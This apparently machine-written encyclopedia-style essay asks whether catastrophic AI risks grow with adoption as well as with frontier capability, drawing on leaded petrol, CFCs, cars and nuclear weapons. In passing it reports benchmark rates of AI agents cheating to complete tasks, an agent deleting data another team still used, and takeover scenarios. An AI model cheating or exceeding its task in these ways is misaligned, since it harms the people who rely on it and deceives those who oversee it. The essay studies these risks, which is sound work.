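# Catastrophic AI risks that grow with adoption rather than with frontier capability

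## Frontier capability, adoption and the claim that each governs its own kind of harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) can change a society either because the models improve or because more people come to depend on existing ones. The *capability frontier* is what the most advanced AI models can do at a given time, whether or not many people use them. *Adoption* is the share of people, firms or decisions that rely on AI, and *diffusion* is the process by which that share rises.

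Policy debate often pairs frontier capability and adoption with different kinds of harm. On this view, progress at the frontier governs catastrophic risk, such as engineered pandemics or machines that escape human control, while the spread of AI through offices, schools and courts governs everyday harm, such as biased decisions, errors and lost privacy. This *simple split* would be convenient for regulators, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and regulators worried about catastrophe would know which companies to watch. It is unclear who believes all of it, and whether it holds depends largely on what "catastrophe" means and on how a model comes to matter.

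### From a model to something people rely on

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes three stages that people often conflate when they talk about "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods that make AI more capable, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that people and businesses can use. Diffusion is the social process through which adoption rises, and it may require firms to reorganise and laws and norms to change.

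The legal scholar Paul Ohm explains the scheme in *The New "Normal"* (2026) with the example of legal research, which passes through every stage. Invention is the stage at which a developer finishes a new language model and can test it. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn remarkably little about the practice of law from this score, because the exam overweights subject knowledge and underweights skills that a standardised test can hardly measure.

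Next, in the innovation stage, a company builds the model into a research tool for lawyers, and the capability becomes available to any firm with a subscription. The important question is now whether lawyers work better with the tool than without it, which the exam score doesn't measure. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives each stage its own measure. For products, it is the "uplift study", a trial of how much the system helps professionals in realistic work.

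Diffusion starts when many law firms take up the tool. Narayanan divides it into early adoption, which surveys can detect, and adaptation, which shows in economic indicators. A lawyer who tries the tool and checks every citation by hand is an early adopter. A firm would be adapting if it hired fewer juniors to run searches, set its fees on the assumption that research takes an hour, and let its old database subscription lapse. The firm relies on the model only once it has made such changes, because an outage would then stop work and a flaw could slip into filings that nobody else reads closely.

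Adoption can take a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor note that factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because the gains came from redesigning the whole factory around it. Software reaches users much faster than dynamos did, but, as they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), "deployment is not diffusion". Their example is the "thinking" models in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

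### What counts as a catastrophe

A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, whether the harm comes in one event or builds up over time. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord's examples, cited in Bales (2025), include a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. A *systemic risk* arises from the connections between the parts of a system and can impair the whole system. Because "systemic" describes how harm arises rather than how severe it is, a systemic risk may or may not be catastrophic.

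Writers disagree about whether slow harm can count as a catastrophe. Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", and excludes a series of events that only add up to something bad. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes that passage and disputes it in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions from AI weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust over the years, until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

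The choice of definition determines which harms are counted. Ord's own example of a permanent dictatorship fits poorly with the single-event reading, since a regime can tighten its hold over decades without any one decisive event. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis leaves more room for slow harm, but it too ends in a triggering event. It therefore excludes a decline with no trigger, even one that ends in the "unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential" that the existential definition describes.

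Narayanan and Kapoor class slow harms as "non-catastrophic but systemic risks". They list massive job losses in specific occupations, concentration of power, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarian rule. They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, and more important than the catastrophic risks if AI develops as other technologies have. Judged by scale alone, some of these harms would qualify as catastrophic, because the end of a democracy harms a whole society however long it takes. According to CADE's summary, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also classes labour-market disruption and risks to human autonomy as "systemic". European law gives "systemic risk" a separate legal meaning.

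### Who holds which part of the split

People often treat existential and social risks as separate subjects. Kasirzadeh finds this separation in research papers and the press, and cites an interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his own concerns from the ethical concerns of the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not think "existentially serious". But sorting harms by severity does not explain what drives them. The arguments that do address what drives them each make part of the claim that frontier capability and adoption govern separate kinds of harm, and omit or reject the rest.

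*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for watching the frontier. It defines frontier AI models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Such abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. Severe risks are those of significant physical harm, or of the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale.

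Anderljung and colleagues argue for intervening at the developer, rather than where people use the model, for three reasons. A dangerous ability can appear without warning. Safeguards on a released model are never fully reliable. Copies also spread. Within a week of Meta's release of LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, users had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites. Rules for hospitals or power companies do little to stop a criminal who has a copy. Anderljung and colleagues suggest using the amount of computation in training as a first rough test of which models to cover, and mention estimates of around 10^26 operations.

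They do not claim, however, that adoption poses no catastrophic risk. They set aside the many questions about widespread use and call frontier regulation only one part of a broader set of policies. In a shorter restatement, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) call for rules on use as well. They also want *widely used* models to be transparent and predictable, so that safety-critical systems built on them can rely on them. This concern about dependence has no obvious place in the simple split.

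The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but doubts that anyone can keep it out of their hands for long. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance drops fast once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Governments can track the most expensive systems, but keeping novices from engineering smallpox means blocking a fixed level of ability, which gets harder and more invasive as that ability gets cheaper.

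Toner's alternative starts from the gap between frontier models and widely available ones. She calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which we know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparations could include teaching operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Modest delays before a capability becomes openly available would lengthen the buffer, as would earlier forecasts of specific dangers. She does not promise that the buffer will be long enough, and she explicitly limits the argument to misuse, excluding AI systems that slip out of human control.

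Toner's account complicates the simple split between frontier capability and adoption but doesn't quite refute it. In that account, the danger depends on how widely a capability has spread, not just on its first appearance at the frontier. But this spread is a matter of who can get the capability, not how many ordinary firms use AI. One group with a copy is enough to pose the threat, so it hardly matters whether 5% or 60% of those firms have adopted AI.

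Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim that frontier capability governs its own kind of harm. They see both benefits and risks as coming mainly from deployment, which makes the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". Anderljung and colleagues would answer that thieves can steal a model before its developer deploys it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect diffusion to take decades, giving institutions time to respond, but it is disputed whether this reassurance applies to harms that grow with diffusion itself.

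They do come close to the other half of the claim, since they rank slow social harms below catastrophe, but they allow an exception. An AI agent (a program that takes actions on a user's behalf) that controlled almost every consumer device might misbehave and cause "catastrophically widespread data loss". They regard the concentration of power as the bigger problem in that scenario, but the data loss would be catastrophic because of the number of devices involved, not the agent's capability.

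Part of the disagreement about pace is over the meaning of "diffusion". Anderljung and Korinek write that a frontier system's capabilities "often diffuse quickly", citing ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in under two months. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their guide, dismiss the same figure as irrelevant to diffusion because two months is too short for people to change how they work. They add that a year later the count had apparently only doubled. Trying a technology is different from depending on it, and each side can be right about the one it has in mind. Quick access is enough to make a bioweapon threat urgent, whereas a labour market changes when employers rely on the technology.

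### Where both stand in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models in December 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. That lag roughly indicates how short Toner's buffer has become for users with enough hardware to run the downloadable models.

More than a billion people use AI. Uptake is rapid but uneven across countries, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as reported in the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. The United States has unusually detailed figures, but they conflict.

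The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes was 3.7% in September 2023, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), and 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Part of that rise comes from a change in the question, which covered only AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 and now covers any business function. That change alone raised the share from about 10% to about 18%. Adoption is much higher among large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) averages six recent rounds of the survey and reports 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

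Other counts are far higher. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, for an average of an hour and a half a week.

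Among employees, too, measured adoption depends on how much use counts. In a two-year study by the polling firm Gallup and two partner organisations, 28% of US employees said they use AI at least weekly, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. A separate tracker, which Nordqvist (2026) describes in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that this use accounted for only 6.3% of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an estimate of between 0.5% and 3.5% for August 2024, so the share of hours has risen from a low base. Hours are a better guide to reliance than a yes-or-no question, but they don't count systems that run unattended, such as one that screens loan applications.

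Four possible catastrophes fit the simple split badly, because each might keep growing more likely as AI spreads even if no more capable model appeared. If hospitals, banks and government offices all rely on the same model, one flaw can make them fail together. Investors whose AI systems react alike may all sell at once and turn a dip into a crash. AI may take over work faster than displaced workers can find other jobs, on a scale that strains a whole society. And people may gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without a sudden takeover by machines.

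## What it means for a risk to grow with adoption

We can write the risk that AI poses in a given year as R(c, a), where c is the capability frontier and a is adoption. This notation only separates the two influences. Nobody has measured R, and neither c nor a is really a single number. European law already assumes that risk depends on both capability and adoption. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach".

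Kasirzadeh sets out several senses of the word "risk". R uses the statistical one, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths counts as 1,000 deaths.

The derivative ∂R/∂a is the extra risk per small increase in adoption when frontier capability stays fixed, and ∂R/∂c is the extra risk per small increase in frontier capability when adoption stays fixed. A gain in capability may also change how much risk further adoption adds, and ∂²R/∂c∂a measures that change. The invented numbers below illustrate this.

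| | Low adoption | High adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 1 | 3 |
| Stronger models | 2 | 10 |

Spreading the weaker models adds 2 units of risk, while spreading the stronger ones adds 8. The interaction is the difference, 6 units. It could also be negative. If the stronger models made fewer mistakes, each new user might add less risk than a new user of the weaker models would.

When adoption and capability interact strongly, it is hard to say how much of an increase in risk is due to each. Suppose risk rises from 1 to 10 when both increase. If adoption rose first, it added 2 and capability then added 7, but if capability rose first, it added 1 and adoption then added 8. Adoption's share of the increase therefore depends on which came first. We can still ask whether more adoption alone would raise the risk.

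### Two tests

An *adoption-driven risk* is one that would keep rising as AI spreads, even if no model more capable than today's best were ever built. It would grow as banks, schools and ministries continued to adopt the models that already exist.

A *capability-driven risk*, by contrast, rises as models improve, even if the same people keep using AI for the same tasks. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that more capable models could do more damage by cheating on tasks even if they cheated no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

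A risk can pass both tests, so the labels aren't mutually exclusive. A frozen frontier is also hard to define, because developers can get more out of an unchanged model by building better software around it or giving it more computation for each answer. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, notes that such improvements complicate estimates of catastrophic risk. They count here as gains in capability because they change what AI can do rather than who relies on it.

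Safety assessments of individual models mostly address capability. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, "directly caused by an AI model". Kasirzadeh objects in the same paper that several models might together exceed a risk threshold even if each falls below it. Widespread automation might also pose a catastrophic risk even if no single system does. An evaluator testing one model in a laboratory would have trouble detecting either problem.

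The published idea closest to the frozen-frontier test comes from Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They define risks created by reach as those that exist only when a particular model is widely used. They focus mainly on bias. A political slant may hardly matter in one conversation, but it could shift public debate when millions of people talk to the same model. The model needn't be near the frontier, and they think such harms are almost certainly happening now.

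Yet Röttger and colleagues also write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". If so, much of the simple split would still hold. But they count only the people who interact directly with one model, and exclude labour-market disruption and the use of models in infrastructure, healthcare and finance. Their conclusion therefore doesn't cover the areas where an adoption-driven catastrophe seems most likely.

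### When the safer model causes more incidents

An AI system with a low fault rate can still cause many faults if it is widely used. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In the December 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other extreme, cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

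Suppose, using invented usage figures, that Astra carries out 100 million tasks a day and Flash one million. At the rates from the tests, Astra would cheat 800,000 times a day and Flash 628,000 times. Astra is far safer for any given task, and if all its users switched to Flash, they would face 62.8 million cheating incidents a day. But Flash's rate is only about 79 times Astra's, so Astra causes more incidents in total once people use it more than about 79 times as much as Flash.

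The real rates in daily work may be quite different. Gray Swan averages its results over 25 test scenarios, and the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for example, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

The severity of each incident also matters. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. Hundreds of thousands of such deletions would be an expensive nuisance. Whether faults can add up to something worse depends on how harm grows with use.

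### How harm grows with use

In the simplest case, total risk grows in direct proportion to use, while the risk of each use stays the same. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of giving wrong medical advice, where the average liability claim is $500,000. The expected cost is $5,000 per consultation, or $5 million for 1,000 consultations and $10 million for 2,000.

Harm can grow faster than use when AI systems affect one another. Ten purchasing agents that respond to each other's orders form 45 pairs, and 20 agents form 190. If each pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of setting off a runaway spiral of orders, we should expect a spiral about every 22 days with ten agents and about every five days with 20. Doubling the number of agents makes spirals more than four times as frequent.

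Sometimes adoption causes no harm until it passes a threshold. For example, ten hospitals might each treat 100 emergency patients a day and have room for 25 more. Some of them run admissions through the same AI system and must turn everyone away when it fails. If two hospitals use it, a failure displaces 200 patients a day, and the other eight can take them all. If three use it, a failure displaces 300, the other seven can take only 175, and 125 go untreated.

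Harm may also arrive long after the adoption that caused it. Suppose 1,000 senior lawyers retire in a country each year and training a replacement takes ten years. In 2026 law firms hand much of their juniors' work to AI and hire half as many trainees. The supply of new senior lawyers stays at 1,000 a year until 2036, when it drops to 500. Even if firms went back to full hiring as soon as they noticed the drop, the shortage would last until 2046. A similar delay helped to hide the harm caused by leaded petrol.

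How much early experience should reassure us depends on which of these patterns the harm follows. If harm is proportional, a trial at 1% of full use should produce about 1% of the eventual harm, and regulators can extrapolate. But a regulator who watched the first two hospitals adopt the admissions system would have seen no untreated patients, and the legal profession would have looked healthy for ten years. People who expect adoption to bring only everyday harm may be picturing proportional growth, in which familiar errors become more common but don't change in kind.

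### Speed, access and dependence

The speed of adoption can affect risk, as well as the level. Suppose that power companies install 1,000 AI control systems, and that safety inspectors can examine 100 a year. The inspectors keep up if the companies install the systems over ten years, but if the companies do it over two, 800 systems are running unexamined at the end. Adoption reaches the same level in both cases, so the backlog comes from speed, and the inspectors would clear it in another eight years without anybody switching a system off. Strictly speaking, R needs a third variable for the speed of adoption.

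This bears on the dispute over whether slow diffusion makes AI safer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades. If they are right, that is reassuring about backlogs of this sort. It is less reassuring about harms that depend on the level of adoption, because slow diffusion eventually reaches the same level, though it gives people more time to notice a problem and respond.

Adoption also differs from *access*, meaning who can get hold of a capability. Toner's argument about misuse depends on access. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that one motivated person with AI might accomplish what used to take a team of experts.

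Access and adoption often rise together, because a popular product reaches malicious people along with everyone else. If one user in 100 million would attempt mass murder, growth from 100 million users to a billion raises the expected number of attempts from one to ten. The whole increase comes from nine more would-be murderers having the model, not from ordinary people using it. So the frozen-frontier test should also hold access fixed. We should assume that anyone who wants the model can already get it, and ask whether more reliance by ordinary people raises the risk.

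An office relies on AI when it uses AI to do its work, and *depends* on AI when it could no longer do that work any other way. Two tax offices that process every return with AI both have 100% adoption, but they can differ in how much they depend on it. If one office keeps enough trained staff to take over, a failure delays refunds by a few days. If the other let its staff go years ago, it pays no refunds after a failure until an engineer has repaired the system.

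Grey and Segerie call it "enfeeblement" when people lose abilities because AI does the mental tasks they used to do themselves. They also imagine that taking part in society could come to require AI, much as it now tends to require a phone number. User counts measure little of this. Röttger and colleagues' proposed measure of reach would give the two tax offices the same score if they had the same number of users, and it would leave out the taxpayers, who wait for the model's decisions but never interact with it.

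### Why accumulative risk is a different category

Adoption-driven risk differs from Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" existential risk, although adoption also builds up gradually. On the accumulative pathway, many AI systems each do limited damage in their own areas, and the combined damage leaves society fragile. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In the standard example, a system with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do it. Its influence reaches every important part of society, and each gain makes the next one easier.

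Kasirzadeh illustrates this pathway with the "perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals hack networked mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities, and fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and disinformation hampers attempts to restore order. Governments are too absorbed in their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

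Adoption doesn't drive every part of this scenario, even though AI appears throughout. It drives the job losses, which come from employers' reliance on AI. But private laboratories with little expertise also use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and that depends on access and capability. The cyberattacks become more sophisticated each time, and some of that improvement would presumably stop if frontier capability stopped advancing. Kasirzadeh's definition classifies risks by the causal path to catastrophe and doesn't include the number of users.

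An accumulative risk can grow with capability, and a decisive failure can depend on wide adoption. Grey and Segerie class the erosion of shared knowledge as an accumulative risk, yet they write that it "grows proportionally with capabilities", because people find more persuasive and realistic output harder to verify. They class the "flash crash" of 2010 as a small example of a decisive failure. Automated traders reacted to one another, and about a trillion dollars of market value vanished within minutes. The crash was sudden, but it required many traders to use automated systems, none of which needed to be advanced by today's standards.

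Cumulative risks and risks that grow with adoption probably overlap a good deal, since a long series of small disruptions usually requires many deployments. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers and concluded that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative rather than sudden. Their review describes what academics have written and deliberately doesn't judge whether any of the risks are plausible.

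One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains around the globe. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but weaker evidence that a collapse could be irreversible, since economies recovered. The scenario's final step, from worldwide disorder to permanent loss, therefore has the least support. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs validation and suggests computer simulations of how the risks interact.

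### Trying the definitions on three cases

The simple split between capability-driven and adoption-driven risks works well for the case of a lone attacker who uses AI to engineer a pathogen. This catastrophic risk is capability-driven because it rises as models become better at biology, even if use stays the same. Wider business adoption of AI would not change the risk if frontier capability and access stayed the same.

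A takeover that begins inside one laboratory seems not to depend on adoption, because it could happen before the model has any outside users. Adoption might still affect how far the takeover gets. In the decisive pathway, Kasirzadeh assumes that the world's infrastructure is extensively connected to the superintelligent system, which lets the disruption spread quickly. Such a system might be able to seize more if society had already put AI in control of its factories and power grids.

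The result of the frozen-frontier test then depends on where we freeze the frontier. Wider adoption adds nothing to this risk if no existing model could attempt a takeover, but it might add a great deal if one could. This is the interaction shown in the table.

The third case is a small harm that a billion people suffer. If a faulty model wastes one minute of each user's day, about 1,900 years of human time are lost daily. This total grows with adoption, but it doesn't endanger any society. A billion small harms are more worrying when they all shift something people share in the same direction.

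Suppose a model has a slight political slant and persuades one user in 200 to switch to the same candidate. In a two-candidate election with 100 million voters, half of whom use the model, 250,000 people change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 500,000 votes, which is enough to decide a close election. If the same number of users had switched in random directions, the effects would have largely cancelled out.

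## Older technologies whose harm became grave only in mass use

A few older technologies stayed much the same while their use spread around the world. Their histories come close to an experiment nobody can run on AI, which would hold the frontier fixed for 50 years to see what further adoption does.

### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid that stops "knock", the premature ignition of petrol in a powerful engine. Thomas Midgley, the chief chemist at General Motors (GM), found that it worked as a fuel additive, and in 1924 GM, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to produce it. The companies kept the word "lead" out of the name and the sales literature to avoid alarming the public, according to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

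The first warning came in 1922, before the additive was widely sold. Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets and endanger public health. The Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked GM's chairman whether the company had considered this. Midgley replied that it had given the question "very serious consideration", although it had no experimental data. He expected the lead on an average street to be undetectable.

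The additive first killed the people who made it. In October 1924 a worker at Standard Oil's Bayway laboratories in New Jersey began to hallucinate and died in a mental hospital within days. Four more workers from the plant died over the next five days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six workers had already died at two other sites. DuPont workers hallucinated insects so often that they called their plant "the house of butterflies."

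New York State banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington in May 1925. Industry speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers and argued that the public faced quite different conditions in the street, where doses were indeed much lower. But Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Alice Hamilton, the country's foremost authority on lead, said that one could control conditions inside a factory but not across a whole country.

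Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health declared leaded petrol safe because he thought 27 months of public sales would have revealed any poisonings. He was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. Whatever his motives, a couple of years of light use could hardly show whether universal use would be safe.

The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. Over seven months the committee studied 252 garage attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers and found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that if use became widespread, "conditions may arise very different from those studied by us", and that longer exposure might lead to chronic disease. It urged the government to keep investigating, but the Public Health Service never did. For the next 40 years, the Ethyl Corporation and GM conducted and paid for all the research on the additive.

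By 1937 at least 70% of American petrol contained tetraethyl lead. A gram of the additive was no more poisonous in 1975 than in 1925. In 1926 the Public Health Service had recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of it per gallon of petrol, an amount that contains about 3 grams of lead. At that limit, a car that burns 600 gallons a year uses a little under 2 kilograms of lead. A hundred such cars use less than 200 kilograms, and 100 million use nearly 200,000 tonnes. This is roughly what American exhausts emitted each year at the peak in the 1970s, for which Needleman and Gee give figures of both 200,000 and 250,000 tonnes.

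*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates how many IQ points Americans lost to childhood lead exposure. It uses blood-lead measurements from 11,616 young children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016, and infers levels back to 1940 from petrol consumption. It then applies an international estimate of how many IQ points children lose at each level. The estimated total for Americans alive in 2015 was 824,097,690 points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost 5.9 points on average.

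The method is far too imprecise to justify giving the total to nine digits. The total also covers all childhood lead exposure, including paint and pipes, though McFarland and colleagues consider petrol the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. A loss of a few IQ points may be hard to notice in one child, but it affected a whole generation. Needleman and Gee note that when average IQ drops by five points, the number of severely handicapped children doubles and the number of exceptionally gifted ones halves.

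On these numbers, leaded petrol was a societal catastrophe, though not an existential one. It therefore shows that, outside AI, wide reach alone can cause a catastrophe.

Mass use also made the harm harder to detect, because few unexposed people were left for comparison. The industry's leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. When critics objected that these men had breathed the same air, he tested villagers outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that the levels considered normal were a product of industry. By studying ancient remains and polar ice, he and his colleagues worked out that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

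### What happened when the lead came out

GM sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. In 1970 it announced that new cars would have catalytic converters to meet clean-air rules. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phase-down in 1973, and the courts upheld the order after a long fight with the industry. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

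Average blood lead in the United States fell even further over a longer period, by more than 90% between 1976 and 1995, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022). The share of young children with at least 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from nearly 80% in the late 1970s to less than 5% by the early 1990s. According to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, 99.8% of young children in the late 1970s had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre, which is above the level at which American doctors now intervene.

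Angrand and colleagues reviewed studies from many countries and found that blood lead fell in all of them as lead was removed from petrol. The timing of the two declines usually matched closely, though bans on lead in household paint and plumbing probably helped too. In Mumbai, however, the lead in each litre of petrol fell by about half between 1985 and 1995, but the city burned about twice as much petrol, so blood lead stayed roughly constant.

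Algeria became the last country to give up leaded petrol for cars in 2021, 99 years after the additive first went on sale.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

Midgley also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which made refrigerators safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs didn't burn and were barely toxic. Manufacturers later put them in air conditioners, foams and spray cans. World production of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, rose from roughly 40,000 tonnes in 1950 to 150,000 in 1960 and more than 800,000 in 1974.

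In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where the gas was going. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of that light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the cycle, so a single atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

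The harm from CFCs depends mostly on how much gas has built up in the atmosphere rather than on how much people release in a given year. Suppose factories release 400,000 tonnes of a CFC every year and the average molecule lasts a century. The atmosphere would hold about 7 million tonnes after 20 years and 25 million after 100, and the total would level off only near 40 million. The damage would therefore keep growing for generations after adoption stopped rising.

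The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. Molina and Rowland had expected a gradual thinning, and nobody had forecast this "ozone hole". In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs. Later amendments required a phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest.

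Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action against CFCs from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. In a simulation by NASA scientists in which production kept growing by 3% a year, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The ozone layer is recovering, but the Antarctic hole will probably not close until the 2060s. CFCs are better evidence than leaded petrol that adoption alone can threaten the whole planet. Leaded petrol shows the damage done when people don't stop using a harmful technology in time.

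### Cars as the hard case

Car crashes killed about 1.25 million people worldwide in 2013 and have killed more than four million in the United States since 1899. Deaths on this scale depend on mass use, but they have not simply risen with it.

In 1949 the statistician Reuben Smeed proposed a formula for annual road deaths:

D = 0.0003(np²)^(1/3)

Here D is the number of deaths, n the number of vehicles and p the population. For a country with 40 million people and 5 million vehicles, the formula gives 6,000 deaths, or 12 for every 10,000 vehicles. With 10 million vehicles, it gives about 7,560 deaths, or 7.6 for every 10,000 vehicles.

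Each doubling of the number of vehicles multiplies deaths by the cube root of two, a rise of about 26%. Deaths per vehicle fall by about 37%, because 1.26 divided by 2 is 0.63. In the notation of the previous section, ∂R/∂a is positive but shrinks as adoption grows. Possible reasons include more experienced drivers, warier pedestrians, better roads and slower traffic.

Australia's annual road deaths rose from 700 in 1925 to 1,483 in 1938 as the number of vehicles nearly tripled, even though deaths per 100,000 vehicles fell from 229 to 173. Smeed's formula, which estimates road deaths from population and vehicle numbers, fits Australia only loosely, giving about 1,030 deaths for 1938.

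In later decades Smeed's formula failed altogether. Governments required seat belts, punished drunk driving and rebuilt dangerous roads, and manufacturers made cars that protected people better in a crash. For Japan in 2008, with roughly 128 million people and more than 75 million vehicles, the formula gives about 32,000 road deaths. Japan had 5,115 that year, and its deaths per person had fallen to a quarter of the 1970 rate.

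Car safety is the best historical support for people who expect society to adapt as a technology spreads. A car crash has a time, a place and a victim, so police can count crashes and engineers can see which changes prevent them, but nobody could identify the moment when a child lost five IQ points to exhaust fumes. Adaptation seems to depend on whether people can see the harm, which is a reason to expect society to respond better to an AI system that disables hospitals than to one that slowly makes people lose a skill.

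Unlike tetraethyl lead, cars also got safer as they spread. We therefore can't tell from the record what would have happened if a billion people had kept driving the cars of 1925.

### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb caused grave harm without mass adoption. The one that American forces dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed about 140,000 people by the end of the year. The United States had only a handful of such weapons, and no other country had any. This case fits the simple split between risks from frontier capability and risks from adoption, because the bomb's capability alone was enough to cause the harm.

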